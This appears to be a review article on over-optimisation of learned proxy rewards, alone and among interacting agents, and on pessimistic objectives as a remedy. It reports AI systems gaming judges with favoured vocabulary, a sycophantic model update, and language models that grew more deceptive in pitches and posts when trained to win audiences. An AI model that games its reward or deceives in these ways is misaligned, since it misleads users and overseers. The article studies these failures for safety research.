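# Over-optimisation of learned proxy rewards among interacting agents, and whether conservative objectives reduce it

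## What over-optimisation of a proxy reward is and how it is measured

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a score after the score has stopped tracking what people want. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a number as reward, and shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. The reward is easy to supply in chess, but nobody knows how to write down a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate driver. Developers therefore collect human judgements, fit a model to them, and use the model's scores as the reward. These scores are a proxy reward, a substitute for the true reward, which is what people want and cannot be measured directly.

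Most of the evidence on over-optimisation concerns single language models. The problem also extends to groups of agents, such as robots in one warehouse, whose joint behaviour people have seldom had the chance to judge. One proposal is to train such agents on a conservative objective, which steers them away from behaviour that the data do not support, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. Most of the concepts needed to understand that disagreement come from the single-agent case.

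### From comparisons to a reward model

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn thousands of such picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual version, in which the chance that a person prefers response $a_1$ to response $a_0$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

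$$P(a_1 \succ a_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a_1) - R(a_0))}}$$

Suppose the two responses have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, for which the formula gives 0.82, so about 82 annotators in 100 should prefer the first response.

A reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked the response that scored 2.0, the loss on that pair is 0.20. If she picked the other one, the loss is 1.70, and the update pulls the two scores towards each other.

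Adding 10 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A more important limit is that the pairs come from the policy before training, so scores for kinds of response that policy doesn't produce are extrapolated.

### Training on the scores

Developers then train the policy to score highly without wandering too far from a reference policy, usually the one they started with. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

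$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved: it is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. A policy that dropped half of a hundred equally likely answers and spread itself evenly over the rest would have moved by log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of distance.

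There is a cruder method that changes no parameters at all. In best-of-n sampling the policy produces n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Larger n means harder optimisation, and the usual formula for the distance travelled is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. (Strictly this is an upper bound.)

### The signature of over-optimisation

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) identifies over-optimisation by a rise in expected proxy reward and a fall in expected true reward from one training step to the next. Both conditions matter because a proxy can be wrong without doing harm. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly.

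Reward hacking is a wider term than over-optimisation and covers any behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving the intended goal. Wahi points out that an exploit can exist before any optimisation begins, or can raise the score while quality stays flat. In one case he reports, a revised prompt raised the pass rate that an AI judge gave to a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its job, did not change, so this was reward hacking with no fall in true reward. The distinction matters in practice because stopping optimisation early prevents a later decline but does not remove an exploit present at step zero.

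Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy scores well on the proxy even on new examples, but the proxy itself is flawed. His leading example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model would validate nearly anything a user told it. On Lambert's account, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the primary rewards. Offline benchmark results looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy.

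True reward can also fall for reasons other than over-optimisation of a learned reward model, and these causes are easy to confuse. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset may overestimate the future reward of actions that rarely appear in the data, even if every recorded reward is correct. An agent may also exploit a loophole in a hand-written checker, such as a set of software tests, which involves no learned model of preferences. A fix for either problem may not work on a faulty reward model.

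### The founding measurement

Plotting the signature requires the true reward, which nobody has. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy alone and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. Querying the gold model costs little, so they could plot whole curves.

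One prompt in their experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the answer with the highest proxy score was a pothole, whose gold score was slightly above the sponge's. Gold scores fluctuate like this on single prompts, but averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rises smoothly, peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing.

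Gao and his co-authors fitted a formula to the gold curve for each method. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and gold reward set to zero at the start, the formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near zero, where its slope is infinite, as the three say themselves. The best-of-n formula has a better pedigree than most fitted curves: they chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, where it predicted well.

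For best-of-n, setting the derivative of the gold reward to zero gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper calls $\alpha/2\beta$ the maximum score, but by the formula it is the position of the maximum.) The paper shows the fitted coefficients only as points on plots, so this example uses round numbers, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The peak is then at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.

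| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, the first ten samples give most of the possible gain in true reward, and every sample after the 147th reduces the true reward. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million samples to reach. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

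If a proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy reward would still raise the true reward, but by less than the proxy reward. If the true reward and the noise had equal variance, the true reward would rise by half as much on average. Noise of this kind lowers the slope of the curve but never bends it down. Gao et al. therefore attribute the downward bend, the $\beta$ term, mostly to extrapolation, in which optimisation moves responses away from those the reward model was trained on and patterns that held in the training data stop holding. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length the data never reached. This is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately.

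Larger reward models did better. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of reward model parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit all sizes, while $\beta$ shrank as size increased. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. Above that threshold, the improvement followed no clear law. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and so gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

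The KL penalty raised the proxy reward a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, without measurably raising the gold reward. Runs with different penalties followed the same gold-reward curve, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping training sooner would have done. Gao and his co-authors warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

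The gold model in this design is itself a reward model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. Lambert describes a different set-up, used by Anthropic, that needs no gold model. Anthropic split the human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. This method shows when a policy has begun to exploit the quirks of one model, but it cannot reveal an error that both models share.

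### What later work has confirmed or revised

Researchers have also found this rise and fall well outside the setting where it was first observed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites similar declines in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as n grows, selection increasingly favours candidate actions whose predicted scores are too high.

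True reward need not rise and then fall as a proxy is optimised. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern inevitable in its abstract, but its theorem is weaker. The theorem shows that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so it could also improve steadily or decline from the first step.

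Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing scaling law for data. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with a proxy grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. Their theory, which treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, gives an upper bound of the same form. The achievable gain is at most proportional to the square root of either $K$, the permitted KL divergence, or roughly $\log M$, whichever is smaller. The fit is very good with noiseless labels ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99) and slightly looser with noisy ones, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm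 fits about equally well. The experiments used no human labels or reinforcement learning, only best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it behaves under optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared AI judges that write out their reasoning with judges that answer at once, on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the policies trained on their verdicts reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the lower ratings. The gold evaluator was also a learned model that answers at once, and a check of a sample with another judge was inconclusive (policies trained with the answer-at-once judges won 42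 of 80 comparisons). The finding is therefore only suggestive, but it is consistent with extrapolation, since a fixed test set contains none of the responses that optimisation will later produce.

Later evidence on the KL penalty appears to conflict. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary proxy, a policy trained under a penalty did much better than one trained without. Raychev and his co-authors found that weaker regularisation gave higher gold ratings across the range they tried. Both findings are consistent with the original result if the penalty slows optimisation. In a comparison of finished runs, it would then help a run that would otherwise have passed the peak in gold reward and hurt one that had not yet reached it.

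The penalty for moving away from the initial policy is also poorly targeted. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that, with the penalty, gold reward kept rising only close to the initial policy. It argues that the region where a reward model is reliable does not match the region within a fixed distance of that policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy.

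A conservative, or pessimistic, objective penalises behaviour whose true reward is uncertain or that the data do not support. For instance, the method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each response's score and then picks the response with the highest adjusted score.

### Several agents at once

The standard model for several learning agents is the Markov game. At each step, every agent picks an action, and their combined actions are called the joint action. The current state and the joint action determine each agent's reward and, together with chance, the next state. The agents may share one reward or have rewards that conflict. A joint policy is the rule by which they all choose actions. With one agent, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a single state and a single move, the game can be written as a table of the agents' rewards for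 each joint action.

For example, two robots meet at a narrow passage, where each can go or wait. The first number in each cell is robot A's reward and the second is robot B's.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −4, −4 | 3, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. "A goes, B waits" is one because A would drop from 3 to 0 by waiting, and B would drop from 1 to −4 by going. "A waits, B goes" is another. In a third, both robots choose at random with specific probabilities.

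The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium by adding up what each agent could gain from its best deviation while the others keep their policies fixed. At an equilibrium it is zero. When both robots wait, each could gain 3 by going, so the gap is 6. When both go, each could gain 5 by waiting, so the gap is 10. The calculation considers one deviation at a time. If both waiting robots went at once, each trying to gain 3, they would collide and get −4 each.

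A Nash gap depends on which reward is used to compute it. Suppose the table holds the true rewards, and a reward model fitted to comparisons that include no collisions mistakenly gives each robot a reward of 4 for a collision. "Both go" is then an equilibrium under the proxy, with a gap of zero, but its gap under the true reward is still 10.

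## How several agents together push a proxy past its limits

In the robot example, the proxy is wrong about one joint action out of four, and neither robot can produce that joint action by itself. A developer who tested robot A only with a partner that always waited would never find the error. Failures like this one can occur because the agents' effects add up, because their combined behaviour moves outside the training data sooner than any single agent's does, or because each agent's learning changes the circumstances in which the others' rewards were accurate.

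### Effects that add up

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) describes the simplest case, which he calls group over-optimisation. Several agents influence one system, and the proxy tracks the true goal only up to a threshold that the agents can cross together but not alone. For example, if the threshold is 10, each agent contributes 4, and every unit beyond 10 lowers the true reward by one, then three agents together reach 12 and lower the true reward by two.

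| Agents | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |

The third agent adds 4 to the proxy and nothing to the true reward, and the fourth cancels half of the true reward that the first two added. Testing the agents one at a time, or in pairs, would reveal no error in the proxy. The safe contribution per agent is 10 divided by the number of agents, so a limit of 5 per agent is right for two agents but double the safe limit for four.

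KL divergence adds up in the same way. If agents choose their actions independently, the divergence of the joint policy is the sum of the individual divergences, so ten agents that have each moved by 0.5 nats have jointly moved by 5. In the best-of-n example above, true reward peaked at 4 nats. If we assume a similar curve for joint behaviour, the ten agents would be past the peak, although each agent alone would be well short of it. A cap on each agent's divergence therefore has to tighten as the group grows.

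In a second toy model, the true reward equals the agents' total contribution up to the threshold, then drops sharply. In the simplest version, it becomes the negative of the total. With the same numbers, one to four agents would get true rewards of 4, 8, −12 and −16. Each agent sees only its own contribution, so even agents that share a goal have no obvious way to keep the total down. Manheim gives the example of groups fishing in several regions, where each group watches its local stock and the whole population collapses once the combined catch is too large.

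Very simple programs can produce this kind of runaway. Two pricing bots on Amazon, each of which computed its price from the other's, once raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one bot charged 1% less than its rival and the other charged 30% more, each round would multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, and a $70 book would pass $20 million in about 50 rounds. Against a rival with a fixed price, either bot would have set its price once and kept it. The bots learned nothing and had no reward model, so the episode is evidence about interaction but not about learned proxies.

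### Five failure modes

Manheim classifies all of these cases as accidental steering, in which several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. It is the first of the five failure modes he describes.

Coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In Manheim's toy model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and need their remaining funds to make use of what they win. If two agents have 10 units each and both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 units left to exploit it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Yet an agent that bids 5 against a rival's 1 takes five-sixths of the resource, which gives both a reason to bid more. Manheim's real-life example is scientists who put effort into grant applications instead of research. A more accurate reward model would not necessarily help, because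 agents can waste resources like this even when each has the right reward.

The other three modes need an adversary. In adversarial misalignment, an opponent looks for cases in which its victim's model is poor. Suppose the victim always picks the option with the highest measured value, which is the true value plus noise. Where the noise has nine times the variance of the true value, only a tenth of an option's apparent advantage is real on average. An opponent who knows where the noise is large can steer the victim there. Similarly, a chess engine can choose the openings in which a particular opponent is weakest. In electricity markets that set prices by a known calculation, a power plant's owner can time its maintenance to move prices in the owner's favour. Manheim says Enron did this legally.

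In a variant of this mode, the opponent's strategy works only if the victim is optimising too. The victim maximises its own goal plus some irrelevant quantity X, while the opponent maximises its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, the opponent's target is uncorrelated with its goal. But once the victim has selected situations in which X is high, the opponent's target and goal rise together.

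Input spoofing and filtering corrupt the data the victim learns from. Fake reviews do this to a rating system. Traders do it by placing orders they mean to cancel, or by hiding real transactions in private venues so that other traders' programs learn from an unrepresentative sample. In goal co-option, the opponent controls something the victim runs on or relies on, and can rewrite the victim's reward function, intercept its output or alter its stored labels. Manheim cites an attack that severely damaged the performance of one type of classifier by changing a limited number of labels.

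The classification covers any metric, learned or programmed. Spoofing and the version of goal co-option that alters labels are the modes most closely tied to learning, because they work through the data. An adversary could use either to corrupt the comparisons used to train a reward model. Adversarial misalignment needs only a proxy with weaknesses, which a learned proxy will usually have. Accidental steering matters most to the question of conservative training, because cooperative agents can cause it even when they all train on the same honestly collected comparisons.

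Manheim doubts that restraint by individual agents would be enough. An agent can satisfice, which means settling for a good choice instead of the best, for example by picking at random among its top-rated options. Manheim thinks this can prevent some accidental over-optimisation but does not protect against exploitation by others or systemic failures caused by interaction. He says this in one sentence and the paper contains no experiments, but his toy model supports it, since four agents that could each contribute 8 and settle for 4 still bring the total to 16.

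### Combinations missing from the data

The toy models assume a threshold but include no mechanism that produces it. With a learned proxy, one likely source is the edge of the training data, where the reward model starts to extrapolate. A system with more agents reaches that edge sooner.

Suppose each agent independently keeps to actions that are familiar from the data 90% of the time. All the agents in a group of five will do so at once 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, and all the agents in a group of ten only 35% of the time, even though each agent behaves the same way in both groups.

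Independence is a strong assumption. If the agents always strayed at the same moments, perhaps because the same unusual situations confused them all, the figure would stay at 90% for any number of agents. If no two ever strayed together, it would be 50% for five agents and zero for ten. Agents trained on one proxy and placed in one environment probably stray together more often than independence implies, which would keep the figure higher, but the size of this effect will differ between systems and has to be measured.

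In another respect the calculation is too generous, because familiar actions can form an unfamiliar combination. Recordings of the two robots might show exactly one of them going at each meeting, sometimes one and sometimes the other. Going and waiting would then both be familiar for each robot, so each would score 100% on individual coverage. If training led each robot to go half the time, independently of the other, they would collide at a quarter of their meetings, even though the data contained no collisions.

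The number of combinations also grows much faster than any dataset is likely to. Ten agents with five possible actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in every state. Manheim uses poker to illustrate how interaction multiplies complexity. In Texas Hold'em, where players share five cards and hold two each, a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by 903, the number of two-card hands that the remaining 43 cards can form. His figures imply a factor of nearly 1,200, apparently because of a slip in the formula. Betting adds more branches, since each player has to interpret the others' bets and allow for bluffs.

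Missing combinations do harm only if the reward model estimates their rewards wrongly. In the earlier robot example, suppose the model fits the other three joint actions exactly and treats each robot's reward as the sum of separate contributions from the two moves. Robot A gets 3 when only A goes, 1 when only B goes, and 0 when both wait, so the model predicts a reward of 4 for A when both go. The same sum gives 4 for B. These are the mistaken rewards from the earlier example. They are a reasonable estimate from the evidence, but the true reward is −4 for each robot.

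If the robots had been working in separate aisles, the same guess would have been right. When the true reward is a sum of one term per agent, data on each agent's own actions are enough, however many combinations are missing. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the risk of over-optimisation unless one also knows how strongly their actions interact. A dataset can also be useful without containing every combination. Unilateral coverage, a weaker condition from the theory of offline learning, requires only that the data cover an equilibrium and the deviations from it by one agent at a time.

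### Rewards that go out of date

A reward that is accurate when developers fit it can also become wrong as other agents learn. Suppose that in the data each robot waits at 90% of meetings and goes at 10%, independently of the other. A reward model scores each robot's move without taking the other's into account, so at best it learns the average result of each move. For robot A, going has an average reward of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−4) = 2.3, because B usually waits, while waiting averages 0.1. The figures for robot B are the same.

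A robot trained on these scores learns to always go. The next table shows the two robots' total reward when neither, one or both have been trained this way.

| Robots retrained | Total proxy reward | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A only | 2.62 | 2.80 |
| A and B | 4.60 | −8.00 |

Retraining A alone is an improvement, and the true reward rises slightly more than the proxy because B now gets 1 whenever it waits. Retraining B as well raises the proxy by the same amount again but makes the robots collide at every meeting. This pattern is typical of over-optimisation, except that here the number of learning agents increases rather than the number of training steps. For each robot, a predicted average of 2.3 would have been correct if the other robot had not changed.

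The reward model in this example fails because it scores each move by the average outcome that used to follow it, and training then changes what follows. The failure is not due to a lack of data on collisions, which make up 1% of the recorded meetings. Scoring the joint action would remove this fault but would require enough data on joint actions, so developers may replace this problem with a lack of data. They could also collect new comparisons after each round of training.

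Manheim makes the same point more generally, observing that the more optimisation acts on a system, the more the system changes, and that agents with implicit models of one another amplify the effect. He suggests that self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, may be especially prone to self-reinforcing errors, because the agent's feedback comes from behaviour that contains the same mistakes. These arguments from first principles establish that the mechanism is possible, and the robots show that it takes very little to trigger it, but neither shows how common it is in practice.

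### Traffic control and sudden transitions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give evidence on flawed proxies in a crowded environment. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy, enlarged the policy's network by two to four orders of magnitude, and measured the true reward as the network grew. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain network size.

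In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy measures the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose twenty cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average is 18. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 400/21, or about 19, so the proxy is higher even though that car never completes its journey.

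This failure involves many vehicles but only one learner. A single policy steers all the autonomous vehicles, and the other cars follow a fixed model of human driving. The researchers also wrote the proxies by hand as formulas, so the experiment involves no learned reward model. It does show that a policy can raise an average over many participants by sacrificing a few, which is a risk in any group that shares one score. It also shows that true reward can collapse with little warning as the optimiser grows stronger. The number of learners never varied, so it remains open whether adding agents instead of parameters would produce similarly sudden drops.

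A flawed proxy may look sound beforehand. In most of the settings, the proxy and true rewards correlated positively even under the trained policy, though more weakly than early in training. Only the average-speed proxy on the merging task correlated negatively with the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random bad policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. Two detectors that averaged the distance between the two policies scored 89% in a traffic bottleneck but only 53% and 55% on the merging task with the average-speed proxy. A third, which used the range of distances instead, scored 71% on that task but 57% on another. The tests covered only 10 to 23 policies per task, so the exact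 figures deserve little weight. Still, the results are a reason for caution about relying on distance from trusted behaviour, since the detectors did badly on one of the clearest failures in the study.

Their review of earlier work mentions a game with several learners, a hide-and-seek environment with three to six agents. The hiders learned to run away endlessly because the designers had set no penalty for leaving the play area, but a lone hider could presumably have found this exploit too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies exploits that spread between coding agents, but a single agent can discover those as well. An experiment can show that interaction causes over-optimisation only if the failure disappears when just one agent learns.

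### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study a case closer to learned proxies. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of twenty characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members had written about the two versions.

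After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for text feedback. Gains are in percentage points above 50%, the win rate expected between evenly matched models.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Gain in win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
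| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also used populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour in posts more often. Out of ten combinations of model and harm, only Llama's disinformation on social media decreased. In one example of these harms, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material. In another, the death toll of a bombing was 78 in the news article but 80 in the post.

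Of the headline figures in the abstract, only those for social media come from a single run. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the method that gained 6.3 points raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The election figures combine the vote gain of one model with the harms of the other. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024, and three checks of the same untrained model varied by more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. The tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much stronger evidence, though the check counted any number absent from the source, which is a narrow meaning of disinformation.

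El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of short biographies. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, but the harms increased less consistently. Averaged over models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, while election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The amount of deception that accompanies winning evidently depends on what the particular audience rewards, as one would expect if the models were learning the quirks of a proxy.

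The two also tested one model's pitches on people, who chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This supports the claim that success with the simulated audience carries over to human buyers. It does not show whether the pitches deceived them, because participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy.

The study has no control that separates the effect of competition from that of ordinary optimisation. One model writes both versions and then learns from the winner, while no rival learns at the same time. This closely resembles best-of-n sampling with n = 2, followed by imitation of the selected answers, and developers collect ordinary human preferences by the same kind of paired comparison. A company with no competitors could train its sales model this way and would presumably get the same result. Measuring the effect of competition would require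 training a model against a fixed rival and against a rival that was also learning, with the same audience and the same amount of training. The paper is decent evidence that optimising for a simulated audience can erode honesty, but very little evidence that having several agents makes the problem worse.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that bid for a contract from a simulated client and may rewrite their own strategies after a session. When the instructions allowed deception, the share of bids that a Qwen model won rose from 0.12 to 0.56 after one revision, and it made more deceptive claims. But even before any revision, in single-round bidding where the instructions did not mention deception, every model told at least one falsehood in at least 84% of sessions. Bidders compete in all three of the study's settings, so the results cannot show how much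 competition contributed to the deception.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It had the same four models debate under ordinary instructions and under instructions that described a zero-sum game, with one winner and removal from the platform for the losers. On persuasive essays, the zero-sum instructions raised a score for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery from 0.27 to 1.18, and the essays' factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. The effect was much weaker on a task with definite answers, where the behaviour score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and accuracy fell from 0.24 to 0.20. Changing the instructions alone can therefore make a group of models less truthful, especially when the task has no definite answer. However, no model was trained during the debates, so this is an effect of competitive framing, not over-optimisation.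 The behaviour score was also lower with ten debaters than with four on every task, although this comparison is loose because the larger group included six additional models.

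## The case for pessimism as the general remedy

Advocates of pessimism propose a single remedy for proxy rewards that overrate behaviour the data do not cover. An agent should judge each option by the lowest true reward that is plausible given the evidence, and choose the option with the highest such value. *From Curiosity to Caution* points out that developers can collect examples of good responses fairly easily but cannot list every way of fooling a reward model. A pessimistic agent does not need such a list, because it avoids whatever is unfamiliar, including exploits that nobody has thought of.

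### The basic guarantee

The view has a short proof behind it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true reward of a policy $\pi$, $\hat J(\pi)$ for the estimate of it from the data, and $b(\pi)$ for a penalty at least as large as the error in that estimate. A pessimistic agent picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest value of $\hat J - b$. For any other policy $\pi'$, which serves as the comparator,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi') - b(\pi') \;\ge\; J(\pi') - 2b(\pi')$$

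The first inequality holds because the estimate for $\hat\pi$ is too high by at most $b(\hat\pi)$. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised score, and the third holds because the estimate for $\pi'$ is too low by at most $b(\pi')$.

The only penalty in the pessimistic agent's guarantee is the one for the comparator policy $\pi'$. If the data cover one good policy well, the agent will do almost as well as that policy, however wrong the estimates are elsewhere. An agent that maximises $\hat J$ alone has a weaker guarantee, $J(\pi') - b(\pi') - b(\hat\pi)$, which also includes the penalty for the policy it chooses, $\hat\pi$. Because it chooses the policy with the highest estimate, it tends to choose one whose estimate has a large error.

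Suppose option A has an average score of 0.6 over 100 samples, and option B scored 0.9 in its only sample. Subtracting a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, lowers A to 0.5 and B to −0.1, so the agent chooses A. If each penalty is at least as large as the error in the average, A's true reward lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If B's true reward is 0.9, the agent loses between 0.2 and 0.4 by choosing A. B would overtake A once it had seven samples if its average stayed at 0.9, but an agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot collect more.

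The penalty in this example is smaller than a careful statistician would choose. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees a probability of at least 73% that the average is within $1/\sqrt n$ of the truth. Raising that to 95% requires a penalty of $1.36/\sqrt n$. The agent also chooses after seeing the scores, so the bounds must hold for all the options at once. With a million options, the 95% penalty rises to about $2.96/\sqrt n$, a little more than twice the penalty for one. Pessimism therefore remains practical when there are many options, provided the good ones have enough samples.

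### From samples to comparisons

Counting samples doesn't work for a language model, because almost none of its possible responses appear in the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, instead assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The task is to learn the weights. In practice, the features might come from the last layers of a pretrained model.

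Their method fits the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. It then forms a set of all the weights that are close enough to this fit to remain plausible. The set is narrow in directions that the comparisons have tested and wide in the others. The method scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the set would give it, and chooses the policy with the highest such score. The score works out as

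$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f\,\left\lVert(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\right\rVert$$

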